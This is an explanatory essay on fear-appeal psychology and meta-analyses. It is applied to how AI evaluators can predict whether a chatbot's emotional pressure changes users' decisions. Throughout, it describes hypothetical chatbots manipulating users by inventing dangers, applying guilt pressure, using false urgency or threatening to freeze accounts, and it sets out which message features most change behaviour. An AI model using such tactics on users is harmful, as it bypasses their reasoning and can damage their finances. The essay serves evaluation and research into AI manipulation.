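# What fear appeal research predicts about when AI emotional pressure changes decisions

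## What a fear appeal is, and how its effect is measured

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to the recipient to get them to take a recommended action. Health agencies use fear appeals to stop people smoking, and advertisers and political campaigns use them too. Psychologists have studied them in controlled experiments since the early 1950s, chiefly with health messages, and practitioners still disagree about whether they work or backfire. In these experiments, everyone in a group usually received the same text, picture or film. A conversational AI system can instead write a frightening message for one person, and write another if that person objects.

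That possibility now occupies the people who test AI models before release. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to find out whether Gemini 3 Pro, a language model made by Google DeepMind, could change what people believed and chose. They also counted manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics in a reply, such as an appeal to fear, an appeal to guilt or false urgency. How often a model uses such cues under given conditions is its propensity. How far it changes beliefs or choices relative to a comparison group is its persuasive effect. (Akbulut and colleagues call this "efficacy", a word to which fear appeal researchers had already given two other meanings.)

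Propensity is the easier of the two to measure, because a second model can label the transcripts, but in these experiments it did not consistently predict the persuasive effect. An evaluator who finds that a chatbot frightens its users therefore still does not know whether the fear will change what they do. The older experiments addressed much the same problem with leaflets and films.

### The four parts of the message

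Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move their savings, and the chatbot replies that a crash is coming and names a fund to switch to. A full version of that reply would have four parts. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) defines them in terms most of the field shares.

Severity is how bad the threatened harm is, for example that a crash could halve the value of the user's savings. Susceptibility is how likely the harm is to happen to this particular recipient, for example because the user's money is in the kind of shares that fall first. A message can add susceptibility with one short sentence. In a 1984 breast cancer experiment, one version of the message gave the statistic that one woman in fourteen develops the disease, and the other added "You also run that risk!"

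The remaining parts concern the remedy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would avert the danger. To encourage it, the chatbot might add that the fund kept its value through the last two crashes. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the action, which the chatbot might encourage by pointing out that switching takes five minutes on a phone. In health research, a typical response efficacy line is that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus. A typical self-efficacy line, from a study of online security, is that readers can easily protect themselves by logging out and choosing better passwords.

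A message can also omit the remedy's merits or deny them. Bigsby and Albarracín separate these two cases, which earlier researchers had mostly grouped together. If the chatbot only names the fund, the user relies on what they already believe about funds. If it adds that no fund is really safe, it gives them a reason to do nothing.

A diagram in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* lists all four terms both as components of the message and as perceptions in the person who receives it. The two need not match, since a saver may read that the crash will be ruinous and still not see it as serious.

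Depicted fear, which is how frightening the content of a message is, also differs from experienced fear, which is how afraid the recipient feels. Experimenters control depicted fear but often don't measure experienced fear. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was then the largest meta-analysis of the subject, statistically combining results from 248 samples of participants. Only 71 samples included a direct measure of fear. The frightening messages did generally frighten people in those samples, but the reader has to assume they did in the rest. Fear can also make people less likely to do what a message recommends. Some respond with defensive avoidance, turning away from the message, denying it or belittling it to feel less afraid. Others show reactance, the motivation to reassert a freedom that a message seems to threaten, which researchers usually measure as anger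 and counter-arguing.

An AI evaluator can code depicted fear directly from the transcript, but even a transcript full of alarming language is weak evidence that the user experienced fear.

### Warnings, threats, guilt and urgency

A chatbot might do several things that could be confused with a fear appeal, and giving an accurate warning is the most similar. *A Dialectical Analysis of the Ad Baculum Fallacy* (Walton, 2014), a philosopher's study of arguments that appeal to force, gives conditions for a warning. The speaker points to a future event that may affect the hearer, has reason to think it would be bad for them, believes the hearer will benefit from knowing in advance, and by speaking offers them a way to avoid it. The condition about belief is awkward to apply to a chatbot, but it is easier to check whether the danger is real.

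A chatbot that accurately tells a saver how far shares fell in past crashes is giving a warning, but not a fear appeal, because it recommends nothing. If it also names a fund and gives those crashes as the reason to switch to it, the reply is a fear appeal, even if every word is true.

A threat differs in who brings about the harm. On Walton's account, a person who makes a threat commits to making sure the bad consequences occur unless the hearer complies. His example is a gangster who tells a shopkeeper to pay protection money because the neighbourhood is dangerous. The sentence is worded as a warning, but both men know it is a threat. An earlier book chapter, *The New Theory of the Underlying Structure of Fear and Threat Appeal* (Walton, 2000), draws the same distinction for advertising, where an advertiser who describes a bad outcome is not offering to cause it. The savings chatbot cannot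 cause a crash either. A chatbot that controlled the user's account and said it would freeze the money unless the user switched would be making a threat.

The difference between a threat and a warning also matters morally. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff to do harm is likely to be more wrong, and wrong in a different way, than a deliberately false warning about harm from elsewhere. The difference matters for prediction too, because the experimenters in the tetanus studies gave warnings and made no threats, so their results are poor evidence about threats.

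Guilt pressure, which Akbulut and colleagues call an appeal to guilt, makes someone feel that they have acted wrongly or harmed others, or that they would do so by failing to act. "Your children will pay for your hesitation" is an example, though the same reply may also warn of the crash. Guilt pressure, too, is not always manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Noggle allows that it may be acceptable to make someone feel guilty about preferring to do something seriously immoral.

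False urgency presses a person to decide by stressing a short deadline or scarce supply, and it need not mention any danger. For example, the chatbot might add that the fund closes to new money at midnight.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, respond when a user says goodbye. One of its six categories, "fear of missing out", covers replies that tempt the user to stay by suggesting a possible benefit or reward. Despite the name, these replies describe no danger, so evidence on fear appeals applies to them only loosely. Another category, in which the chatbot implies that the user's departure hurts it, is closer to a guilt appeal.

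In their evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues define "appeal to fear" more narrowly than psychologists define "fear appeal". They include only cases where the model stirs up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. Most public health campaigns would not qualify. This restriction is sensible, as the following case shows.

A user tells a chatbot that they have had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. The chatbot urges them to call an ambulance. It explains that the pain may mean a heart attack, that a heart attack can kill quickly, that paramedics can start treatment on the way to hospital, and that the user only has to dial the number and unlock the front door. This message has all four parts of a fear appeal. It will probably frighten the user, and it should, because the urgency is real.

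The reply gives the user true and relevant reasons that would survive scrutiny. Akbulut and colleagues call something manipulative only if it deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, so nothing in the reply is manipulative in their sense. *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026), a review of how different disciplines treat fear in language, reports that communication scientists do not regard a fear appeal as manipulative if its author uses it with care and includes helpful information. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), the framework that supplies the list of cues, also acknowledges that AI persuasion can bring benefits as well as harms.

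Process harm, the wrong done by bypassing someone's reasoning, needs a separate account from outcome harm, the damage done if they then decide badly. If the chatbot invents the crash and the user happens to end up in a better fund, there is process harm but no outcome harm. If the chest pain turns out to be indigestion, the user has lost an evening and an ambulance crew has lost an hour, so there is some outcome harm, but nobody has manipulated anyone.

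### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

Fear appeal researchers measure attitudes, intentions and behaviour. An attitude is an evaluation, usually recorded on a scale between opposites such as wise and foolish. An intention is a plan, which participants report by agreeing with a statement about what they will do or by answering a yes-or-no question. Behaviour is what they then do. Many studies also measure this by asking participants, but the better ones check records, such as whether a patient's file shows a vaccination.

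A saver may come to think a fund is a wise choice, plan to switch to it on Monday, and then never do it. People who ask whether an AI's emotional pressure changes decisions mostly care about behaviour, in this case whether the money moves, but much of the evidence is about attitudes and intentions. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged whichever of the three outcomes each sample offered into a single figure, reasoning that they tend to move together. Bigsby and Albarracín did the same with intentions and behaviour. The headline figure from either meta-analysis therefore partly reflects what people said they thought or planned.

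Feelings can also change without directly affecting the choice. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), an experiment on charitable giving with 360 participants, a chatbot's projected personality influenced people's perceptions and emotional state but did not directly affect their donations. The researchers suspect an indirect effect, in which negative emotion makes people more compliant.

Akbulut and colleagues' finance task is close to the savings example and includes something like all three outcomes. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to a model that was pushing one of the two, and divided the money again. The experimenters then offered them a meeting with a financial adviser and, finally, a small cash bonus that they could keep or stake on their chosen strategy. Only the bonus choice put participants' own money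 at risk, and it shows how confident they were in their final strategy, whichever fund it favoured.

### Reading the numbers

Studies that use rating scales usually report d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals within a group differ. Suppose savers rate how strongly they intend to switch on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read a neutral message average 3.0, those who read about the crash average 3.6, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 0.6 divided by 1.5, or 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a hundred-point one.

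A yes-or-no choice needs a different measure, the odds ratio. The odds of a choice are the number of people who made it divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the finance task, among participants who talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues, 713 staked bonus money and 431 did not, so the odds were 1.65. In the comparison group, whose members read cards arguing for one of the funds, 531 staked money and 489 did not, so the odds were 1.09. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.52. This ratio reflects the whole conversation, including all the cues and ordinary arguments, so it does not measure the effect of fear alone.

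Both meta-analyses convert odds ratios to d with the same formula:

d = ln(odds ratio) / 1.81

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that people have a continuous inclination to say yes, and that they say yes when it passes some threshold. If inclinations follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, then the logarithm of the odds ratio is the distance between the two groups' curves, and each curve's standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81. For the finance task, ln(1.52) is 0.42, and dividing by 1.81 gives a d of 0.23.

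An evaluator can't use either measure alone to work out how many people changed their decision, because that number also depends on the base rate, the share who would have made the choice anyway. The table shows the results of applying the formula in reverse to two base rates.

| d | Odds ratio | If 5% would switch anyway | If 50% would switch anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 5.9% | 54.5% |
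| 0.3 | 1.72 | 8.3% | 63.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 11.5% | 71.2% |
| 0.8 | 4.25 | 18.3% | 81.0% |

With an effect size of d = 0.3, a chatbot talking to a hundred savers would lead about three more of them to switch if few would have switched anyway, and about thirteen more if half would have.

Tannenbaum and colleagues estimate the average effect of fear appeals at 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. The interval expresses the uncertainty in the estimate. If they repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. This interval is narrow and excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the average effect. The comparison is loose, though, because some comparison groups saw no message, some saw a neutral one and some saw a milder fear appeal. The 0.29 is therefore the effect of more depicted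 fear compared with less.

The interval also describes only the average effect. Heterogeneity is how much the true effect differs between studies. A common measure of it is I², which estimates the percentage of variation among results that is not due to chance, and in this meta-analysis it was 85%. One group of 27 people in a driving study had an effect of −0.76, meaning they moved away from the recommendation, while a sample of 72 in another study had an effect of 3.01. Results from samples that small vary a good deal by chance, but chance accounts for only about 15% of the variation overall. A particular chatbot's warning about a particular crash could therefore have an effect well outside the range from 0.22 to 0.35.

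## What the theories of fear appeals predict

Since 1953 psychologists have proposed several theories of why some frightening messages persuade people and others do not. The theories disagree most about messages that frighten people without telling them how to avoid the danger, so this section compares two versions of the savings chatbot's reply. The bare warning covers only severity and susceptibility, and urges the user to protect the money without saying how. The warning with a fund is the full four-part reply. The outcome to predict is whether the user moves money out of shares, which is possible after either reply.

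### Fear as a drive

Hovland, Janis and Kelley proposed in 1953 that fear works like thirst. Fear is unpleasant, so people look for something that ends it, and they learn to repeat whatever does. *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (Shen and Dillard, 2014) explains that this theory attributes persuasion to the relief that follows fear. A saver who reads about the fund imagines their money is safe, feels better and comes to favour the fund. If nothing in the message brings relief, the saver has to find it elsewhere, perhaps by deciding that the chatbot is wrong.

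In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) tested how much fear is useful. They prepared three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, all with the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version stressed pain, disease and bodily damage. The moderate version described these dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. They divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into three lecture groups and a control group. The students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, immediately after it and a week after it.

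Students learned the facts equally well from all three lectures. Those who heard the strong version found their lecture the most interesting, but they also disliked it most and complained most about its content. Their dental habits did not change significantly. The students who heard the minimal version followed the advice most closely and were the most resistant to opposing arguments a week later. Janis and Feshbach suggested that when the advice does not fully reassure people, a strong appeal can leave them tense, and they then ignore the threat or play it down.

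The idea that too much fear backfires goes back to this experiment, which showed only that the strong lecture failed to improve the students' habits, not that it made them worse. The experimenters also relied on questionnaires to learn what the students did at home.

Other researchers soon found the opposite. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* reports several successful replications of the dental study, but also describes an experiment by Leventhal and colleagues in which a high fear appeal persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots than a moderate one did.

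Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, show how these conflicting results correspond to different signs in one equation. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from −1 to 1. If frightening content changes attitudes only by making people afraid, then:

correlation of depicted fear with attitude = (correlation of depicted fear with experienced fear) × (correlation of experienced fear with attitude)

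Suppose the correlations on the right are 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.2, so the amount of alarming language in a transcript would predict the user's attitude only weakly, even though fear itself mattered a good deal. In the simplest form of drive theory, both correlations are positive, and more alarm always persuades more. Miller put forward a rival view in 1963, that frightened people stop listening, which makes the last correlation and the product negative.

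Janis tried to reconcile the two in 1967 with an upside-down U-shaped curve. People with little fear dismiss the warning, people with a lot of fear deny it, and people in between are alert enough to take advice. But Janis and Leventhal held that the best level of fear varies with the message, the situation and the person. The dental lecture could therefore lie beyond the peak and the tetanus message short of it, and no comparison of two levels could prove the theory wrong. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that testing the curve properly requires at least three levels of depicted fear within one study. The curve is wrong if high fear works better than moderate fear in such a study, and the meta-analyses have generally contradicted it.

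Shen and Dillard object that nearly all these tests compared more frightened people with less frightened ones, whereas the original theory concerned a rise and fall of fear within one person. They reanalysed data on a message urging flu vaccination and found that participants' fear rose and then fell, and that the shape of this curve predicted persuasion. Conversations with a chatbot suit this kind of study because the chatbot can alarm a user in one reply and reassure them in the next. An evaluator who measures fear only at the end would miss the change.

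### Controlling the danger or the fear

In 1970 Leventhal proposed what became known as the parallel process model, in which a frightening message can start two processes, danger control and fear control. Danger control is problem-solving, such as when the saver looks up the fund's record and checks the fees. A saver who closes the app and thinks about something else in order to feel better is engaging in fear control. The two processes can happen at the same time, and fear control can interfere with danger control.

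The distinction has lasted, but the model offers little basis for predicting which process will dominate. Boster and Mongeau quote Leventhal as expecting fear and persuasion to mostly rise together. Shen and Dillard derive a negative relationship from the same model, and Sternthal and Craig derived a curve from it in 1974. Rogers complained that Leventhal had not specified which features of a message trigger each process. Boster and Mongeau called the model unfalsifiable because any result of a fear appeal experiment would fit it.

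To test the model, a researcher would have to specify in advance which conditions lead people into fear control. Rogers and Witte each tried to identify them.

### From multiplying to adding

Rogers (1975), in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, replaced the single quantity of fear with beliefs about severity, susceptibility and response efficacy. Together they produce protection motivation, the drive to take steps against the threat. In the 1975 theory they multiply:

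protection motivation = severity × susceptibility × response efficacy

Suppose a saver's beliefs about a crash are scored from 0 to 10. Multiplying a severity of 8, a susceptibility of 5 and a response efficacy of 6 gives 240. If the saver believes that nothing can protect the money, response efficacy is 0, so the product is 0 however severe the crash seems. Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* traces this multiplication rule to expectancy-value theories, which hold that people do not pursue a goal if they think it is worthless or impossible.

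Multiplying the beliefs also makes each one matter more when the others are strong. With susceptibility still at 5, raising severity from 4 to 8 adds 120 points if response efficacy is 6, but only 20 if it is 1. If the beliefs were added instead, the same change would add 4 points in both cases. An experimenter can therefore test for multiplication by checking whether increasing the threat's severity has a larger effect on people who feel susceptible or who trust the remedy.

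The evidence went against the multiplicative rule. *Fear Appeals Motivate Acceptance of Action Recommendations* (Das, de Wit and Stroebe, 2003) cites a 1960 study in which greater severity had less effect on people who felt vulnerable than on those who did not. In 1983 Rogers wrote that "the original multiplicative combination rule has been rejected" (quoted in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research*, Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues, 2024).

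The revised theory has two appraisals, and the components of each add together. In threat appraisal, severity and susceptibility increase the motivation to act, and the rewards of carrying on as before reduce it. For the saver, those rewards include the gains from staying in shares if no crash comes. In coping appraisal, response efficacy and self-efficacy increase the motivation to act, and the costs of acting, such as switching fees, reduce it. Components of different appraisals can still interact, so the effect of a threat may depend on how well the saver thinks they can cope. But a finding that severity matters only to people who feel susceptible would contradict the revised theory.

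Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, tested adding self-efficacy to protection motivation theory. They gave 153 undergraduate smokers invented essays that varied how likely and how serious the harms of smoking were, how much quitting would help, and how able smokers were to control their habit (self-efficacy). Smokers expressed stronger intentions to quit when the essay made harm seem more likely or quitting more effective. Self-efficacy also affected intentions directly and interacted with both the likelihood of harm and the effectiveness of quitting. The experiment measured only intentions, not whether anyone quit.

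Researchers disagree about the role of fear in the theory. Newcastle University's account places fear between threat appraisal and motivation, but Siponen and colleagues argue that Rogers explicitly rejected that role. If they are right, a chatbot could persuade the saver to move money just by changing the saver's beliefs about the crash and the fund, even if the saver never felt afraid.

### When threat exceeds efficacy

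In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) set out to explain why some fear appeals fail. Witte's extended parallel process model keeps Leventhal's two processes and uses Rogers's components to predict which will dominate. Witte's later chapter, *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes the model's sequence in detail.

The saver first judges how bad a crash would be and how likely it is to hit their own savings, a step called threat appraisal. If the danger seems trivial or remote, they stop thinking about it, however good the remedy is. Witte's example is radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public barely responded, and people tended to assume that their own homes had below-average levels.

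If the threat seems serious, fear motivates the saver to assess efficacy, meaning whether the fund would protect the money and whether they could manage the switch. If the message doesn't address this, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs. A warning alone therefore affects savers differently. One who already knows how to move money into a savings account may feel able to deal with a crash, while one who has never managed an investment may not.

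The saver then weighs efficacy against threat, deliberately or automatically. As long as perceived efficacy is greater, danger control dominates and the saver adopts the advice. Once perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy, at what Witte calls the critical point, fear control dominates. The saver then manages the fear rather than the crash by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or getting angry with the chatbot for pushing. In this model, the level of threat determines how strongly people respond, and the level of efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

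The model predicts that the effect of alarm depends on efficacy. If the saver is sure of the fund, more alarm always produces more switching, while if the saver sees no way to avoid the threat, it always produces more rejection. If the saver is moderately confident, switching rises with alarm up to the critical point and then falls, so Janis's upside-down U is a special case of the model. The model fails if people with low perceived efficacy continue to become more likely to accept the advice as perceived threat rises.

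Applying the model to an individual requires locating the critical point. The Communication Initiative describes a 12-question scale for this, which subtracts a person's total threat score from their total efficacy score. A positive result indicates danger control. The subtraction assumes that one point of efficacy offsets exactly one point of threat, but the theory does not specify that ratio. If the threat questions were worded so that people agreed with them more readily, the scale would move some people from danger control to fear control even though they felt no different.

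Popova's 2012 review, as summarised in the encyclopedia article *Extended parallel process model*, found that some of the model's hypotheses lacked empirical support and that questions remained about how to measure its key concepts. Experimenters also often don't measure how much fear people feel, which makes the model hard to falsify. Its defenders can say that efficacy must have exceeded threat if a message works, and that threat must have exceeded efficacy if it fails.

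Some of the evidence for the model also fits rival theories. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed 164 college students twice about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. The results fit all the model's hypotheses about danger control, but protection motivation theory also predicts that people who see a serious threat and a workable response will protect themselves. The model's more distinctive claim is that people facing the same threat will reject the message when their perceived efficacy is low.

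Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, came closer to the savings comparison. They showed 230 people in Mexico and Chile a Red Cross course on the dangers of smoking, drinking, poor diet and inactivity. Some saw only the dangers, while others also learned how changing their habits would help and how to change them. There were no significant differences between the versions, but the study was planned to detect a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed a small one. A defender of Witte's model could also reply that everyone already knows exercise is healthy, so even the participants who saw only the dangers had a remedy in mind.

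People may not believe in a remedy just because a message includes one. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* (Sun, Wang and Jiang, 2021) tested warnings about e-cigarettes on 333 young people in China, and the versions written to convey high efficacy did not raise perceived efficacy in the sample as a whole. An evaluator should therefore note that the chatbot recommended the fund and also ask users whether they believe it would protect them.

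### Defensiveness that helps persuasion

Defensive reactions work against the message in every account described so far that includes them. In the stage model, which Das and colleagues set out in 2003, they instead work in favor of the part of the message that recommends an action. De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007) state directly in *The impact of vulnerability to and severity of a health risk* that defensive processing contributes to persuasion.

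In the first stage people appraise the threat, and in the second they appraise the remedy. A saver who feels personally exposed to a severe crash does not want to believe in it, so they search the warning for errors and exaggerations. If the evidence is reasonably good, they can't dismiss it completely. They still want reassurance when they reach the recommendation, so the same defensiveness leads them to look for reasons to think the fund will work and to judge the arguments for it generously. By contrast, someone who reads about a severe danger that does not affect them should weigh the arguments carefully and fairly.

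The model therefore predicts that weak arguments for a remedy will persuade people who feel vulnerable about as well as strong ones. Das and colleagues tested this with 184 students at Utrecht University. The students first rated how likely they were to ever suffer a stress-related illness, and the researchers split them at the median into high and low vulnerability groups. Some students then read that stress has mild consequences, such as cold hands, while others read that it has serious ones, such as heart disease. Finally, they all read a letter recommending stress management training that gave either three strong or three weak arguments for it.

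On a nine-point scale, students who felt vulnerable rated their intention to take the training at 5.01 on average, compared with 3.88 for the others. Argument quality did not significantly affect intentions, even though students rated the weak arguments as worse. The comparison between the groups is flawed because the researchers measured vulnerability in this experiment instead of assigning it. Students who expected to suffer from stress may have wanted the training before they read anything.

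As Tannenbaum and colleagues summarise it, the model also predicts that emphasising severity alone should improve attitudes, while emphasising susceptibility alone should improve intentions and behaviour. A chatbot that describes a catastrophic crash might make the saver think better of the fund, but telling the saver "your shares will fall first" should do more to get the saver to move the money.

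If the stage model is right, compliance with a fear appeal can be a sign of impaired judgement. A saver might switch to a bad fund because fear made poor arguments for it look adequate. If a chatbot deliberately caused this, it would be close to what Akbulut and colleagues mean by manipulation.

### The savings example under each theory

The table shows what each theory predicts will happen as the chatbot makes its warning more alarming. The middle column is for a user who knows of no remedy, and the last column is for a user who has at least some confidence in the fund.

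| Theory | Bare warning | Warning with a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Drive theory with Janis's curve | Fear finds no relief, so denial grows | More users move money, then fewer once the fund no longer reassures them |
| Parallel process model | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
| Protection motivation, 1975 | No effect | More users move money, especially those who trust the fund |
| Protection motivation, 1983 | Some users may still move money | More users move money |
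| Extended parallel process model | Denial and anger grow, and fewer users move money | More users move money until threat exceeds efficacy, then fewer |
| Stage model | Users look for flaws in the warning, and few move money | More users move money, even if the arguments for the fund are weak |

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hypothesis about messages that don't say why the recommended action would help. The strong hypothesis predicts that these messages make the user less likely to act than if the chatbot had said nothing. The weak hypothesis predicts that they are less effective than messages that do explain this, or have no effect. Witte's model suggests that the strong hypothesis holds for users who see no way to avoid the threat, whereas the 1975 version of Rogers's theory is compatible only with the weak one.

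Boster and Mongeau reviewed the evidence in 1984 and concluded that none of the theories was consistent with it. Moussaoui and colleagues report that Mongeau later reached much the same conclusion. The predictions in the table are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test on chatbots.

The middle column may also describe few real conversations. Many savers know that they could sell their shares and hold cash, and a user who doesn't know this can ask the chatbot what to do. The chatbot then provides the remedy in its next reply, when the user is already frightened.

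The user's response depends partly on how good the chatbot's arguments for the fund are, and Witte's model and the stage model disagree about how. If the arguments are weak, Witte's model implies that the user will doubt the fund and that further alarm will push them towards denial. The stage model implies that further alarm will make the user more willing to accept the weak arguments. An evaluator could test this by varying the alarm and the quality of the arguments separately, and recording where the user puts their money.

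## What the large meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses can show which of these predictions hold on average across many experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues searched two research databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and asked other researchers for unpublished data. By February 2015 they had 430 candidate articles. They kept 127 articles, about 9% of them unpublished, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people.

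Tannenbaum and colleagues included only experiments in which different groups saw different amounts of depicted fear. If a study had several groups, they compared the group that saw the most frightening message with a group that saw no message. If there was no such group, they used one that saw a neutral message or, failing that, a milder fear appeal. The average d of 0.29 (0.22 to 0.35) therefore reflects roughly the largest contrast in each study. For the savings chatbot, the nearest equivalent is its most alarming reply compared with its calmest one, or with no advice at all. Adding one alarming sentence to an ordinary reply should have a smaller effect.

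The participants were 23 years old on average, and 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students. Older samples did not respond reliably more or less than younger ones. In about four in five samples, researchers measured outcomes on the same day as the message. Many of the messages were public service announcements. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that a warning from a company would persuade less than one from a respected public body, but they could not test this because too few studies described the source. The effect of the source matters for commercial chatbots, because users may or may not think a chatbot has something to sell.

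Tannenbaum and colleagues found little sign that journals' tendency to prefer positive results had inflated the average effect. Effects were not systematically larger in small studies than in big ones, and samples from dissertations and conference papers averaged 0.32, compared with 0.28 for journal articles.

### Other syntheses

Other meta-analyses mostly agree that fear appeals persuade, but disagree about how much. Bigsby and Albarracín list six with positive average effects, ranging from 0.08 to 0.52. The six include meta-analyses by Tannenbaum and colleagues, Boster and Mongeau (1984), and Witte and Allen (2000). The last two both found that persuasion rose with fear and did not fall at high levels of fear.

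The main dissent comes from Peters, Ruiter and Kok, who in 2013 counted only effects on behaviour. The average effect across their eight comparisons was 0.11, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.22). Working back from that p-value gives a confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.29, so their result is compatible with both no effect and the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found.

Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis left out attitudes and covered studies up to September 2019. It found an average effect of 0.31 across 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. This is only weak confirmation of Tannenbaum and colleagues' result, because Bigsby and Albarracín started from the same list of studies, their search added only 15 comparisons, and Albarracín worked on both projects. The agreement mainly shows that the average changes little when the inclusion rules change.

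The two meta-analyses disagree about topics other than health. Tannenbaum and colleagues found about the same average for health messages (0.28) as for the rest (0.31). After adjusting for the kind of remedy information in each message, Bigsby and Albarracín found 0.55 for cancer but 0.13 for driving and 0.06 for the environment. They mention retirement saving warnings as a common fear appeal that needs more research. An evaluator who applies the 0.29 to financial advice is therefore extrapolating, and the true figure could well be lower.

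### Which actions and messages showed larger effects

A moderator is a feature of the message, the action or the audience that is associated with a larger or smaller effect. The table gives the average effects Tannenbaum and colleagues found for the moderators most relevant to decisions. A message counts here as depicting severity or susceptibility if it did so more strongly than the comparison message.

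| Feature | Average d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| Collectivist culture | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.66 | 29 |
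| Individualist culture | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.33 | 219 |

Messages that recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, had about twice the effect of messages that recommended a repeated one, such as exercising. The usual explanation is that doing something once takes less effort than continuing to do it. Many of the choices that worry AI evaluators are one-time actions, such as moving savings into a fund, which takes only a few minutes.

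Tannenbaum and colleagues treat two categories as different only if their intervals do not overlap. By that fairly strict rule, messages that depicted both severity and susceptibility did better than messages that depicted neither, but not clearly better than messages that depicted severity alone.

These results also test the stage model. Severity alone improved attitudes, as the model predicts, but it also improved intentions (0.20 to 0.39), which counts against the model. Tannenbaum and colleagues regard the prediction about susceptibility alone as supported, because it improved intentions and behaviour but had no significant effect on attitudes. However, the interval for attitudes runs from −0.51 to 1.47, which is too wide to rule out much. A message depicting both severity and susceptibility seems most likely to change what people do, with an interval for behaviour of 0.24 to 0.63. A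 chatbot can easily depict both if the user has already told it which shares they own.

Effects were also larger in samples with more women. Each additional ten percentage points of women was associated with an increase in d of about 0.03, or 0.31 between an all-male and an all-female sample. The relationship was not significant for behaviour alone.

The table's two intervals for culture overlap. An earlier analysis of the same data, in Tannenbaum's dissertation, reported a larger effect in collectivist cultures. But that analysis assumed that all the studies shared one true effect, which makes intervals too narrow when the true effect varies between studies.

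*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024), a later review of 54 articles, counted how many studies found a significant effect on the intention to get vaccinated. About 82% of the studies in non-Western countries did, compared with 35% in Western ones, which seems to revive the cultural difference. But such a count depends on how many people each study recruited, and it does not measure the size of any effect. Some of the Chinese studies also found that fear lowered intentions. The review's result for women was in the opposite direction from the meta-analysis, with 40% of the studies on women finding an effect, compared with 52% of those on adults in general, but that difference was not significant.

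### Why these comparisons are correlational

Within each experiment, researchers usually decided at random who saw the frightening message, but the moderators that differed between experiments, such as whether the message recommended a one-time action or whether the participants were women, were not randomly assigned. Studies that differ in one of these ways usually differ in others, so an effect attributed to a moderator may have another cause. Tannenbaum and colleagues make this point and call for experiments that vary the moderators directly.

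For example, 17 of the 29 samples from collectivist cultures come from articles by one author, Fukada. Sixteen of those 17 consisted entirely of women, and 16 received a message recommending a one-time action. The 17 samples have a simple average of 0.62, so they raise the figures for collectivist cultures, women and one-time actions all at once. The other 12 collectivist samples have a simple average of 0.24, almost the same as the individualist figure in the table. The apparent effect of culture may come mostly from Fukada's experiments, and nobody can tell from these data whether the participants in them responded strongly because of their culture, their sex, the action or something else about the procedure.

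The difference between one-time and repeated actions is still the most useful of these results for an evaluator, because it is large and has a plausible explanation. Setting a lower threshold for women or users in Asia based on this evidence would be risky.

### The ceiling on depicted fear

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested Janis's curve against the simplest form of drive theory by comparing the highest and middle levels of depicted fear in 21 samples from studies with at least three levels. The average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They suggest that beyond some point, depicting more fear neither helps nor harms.

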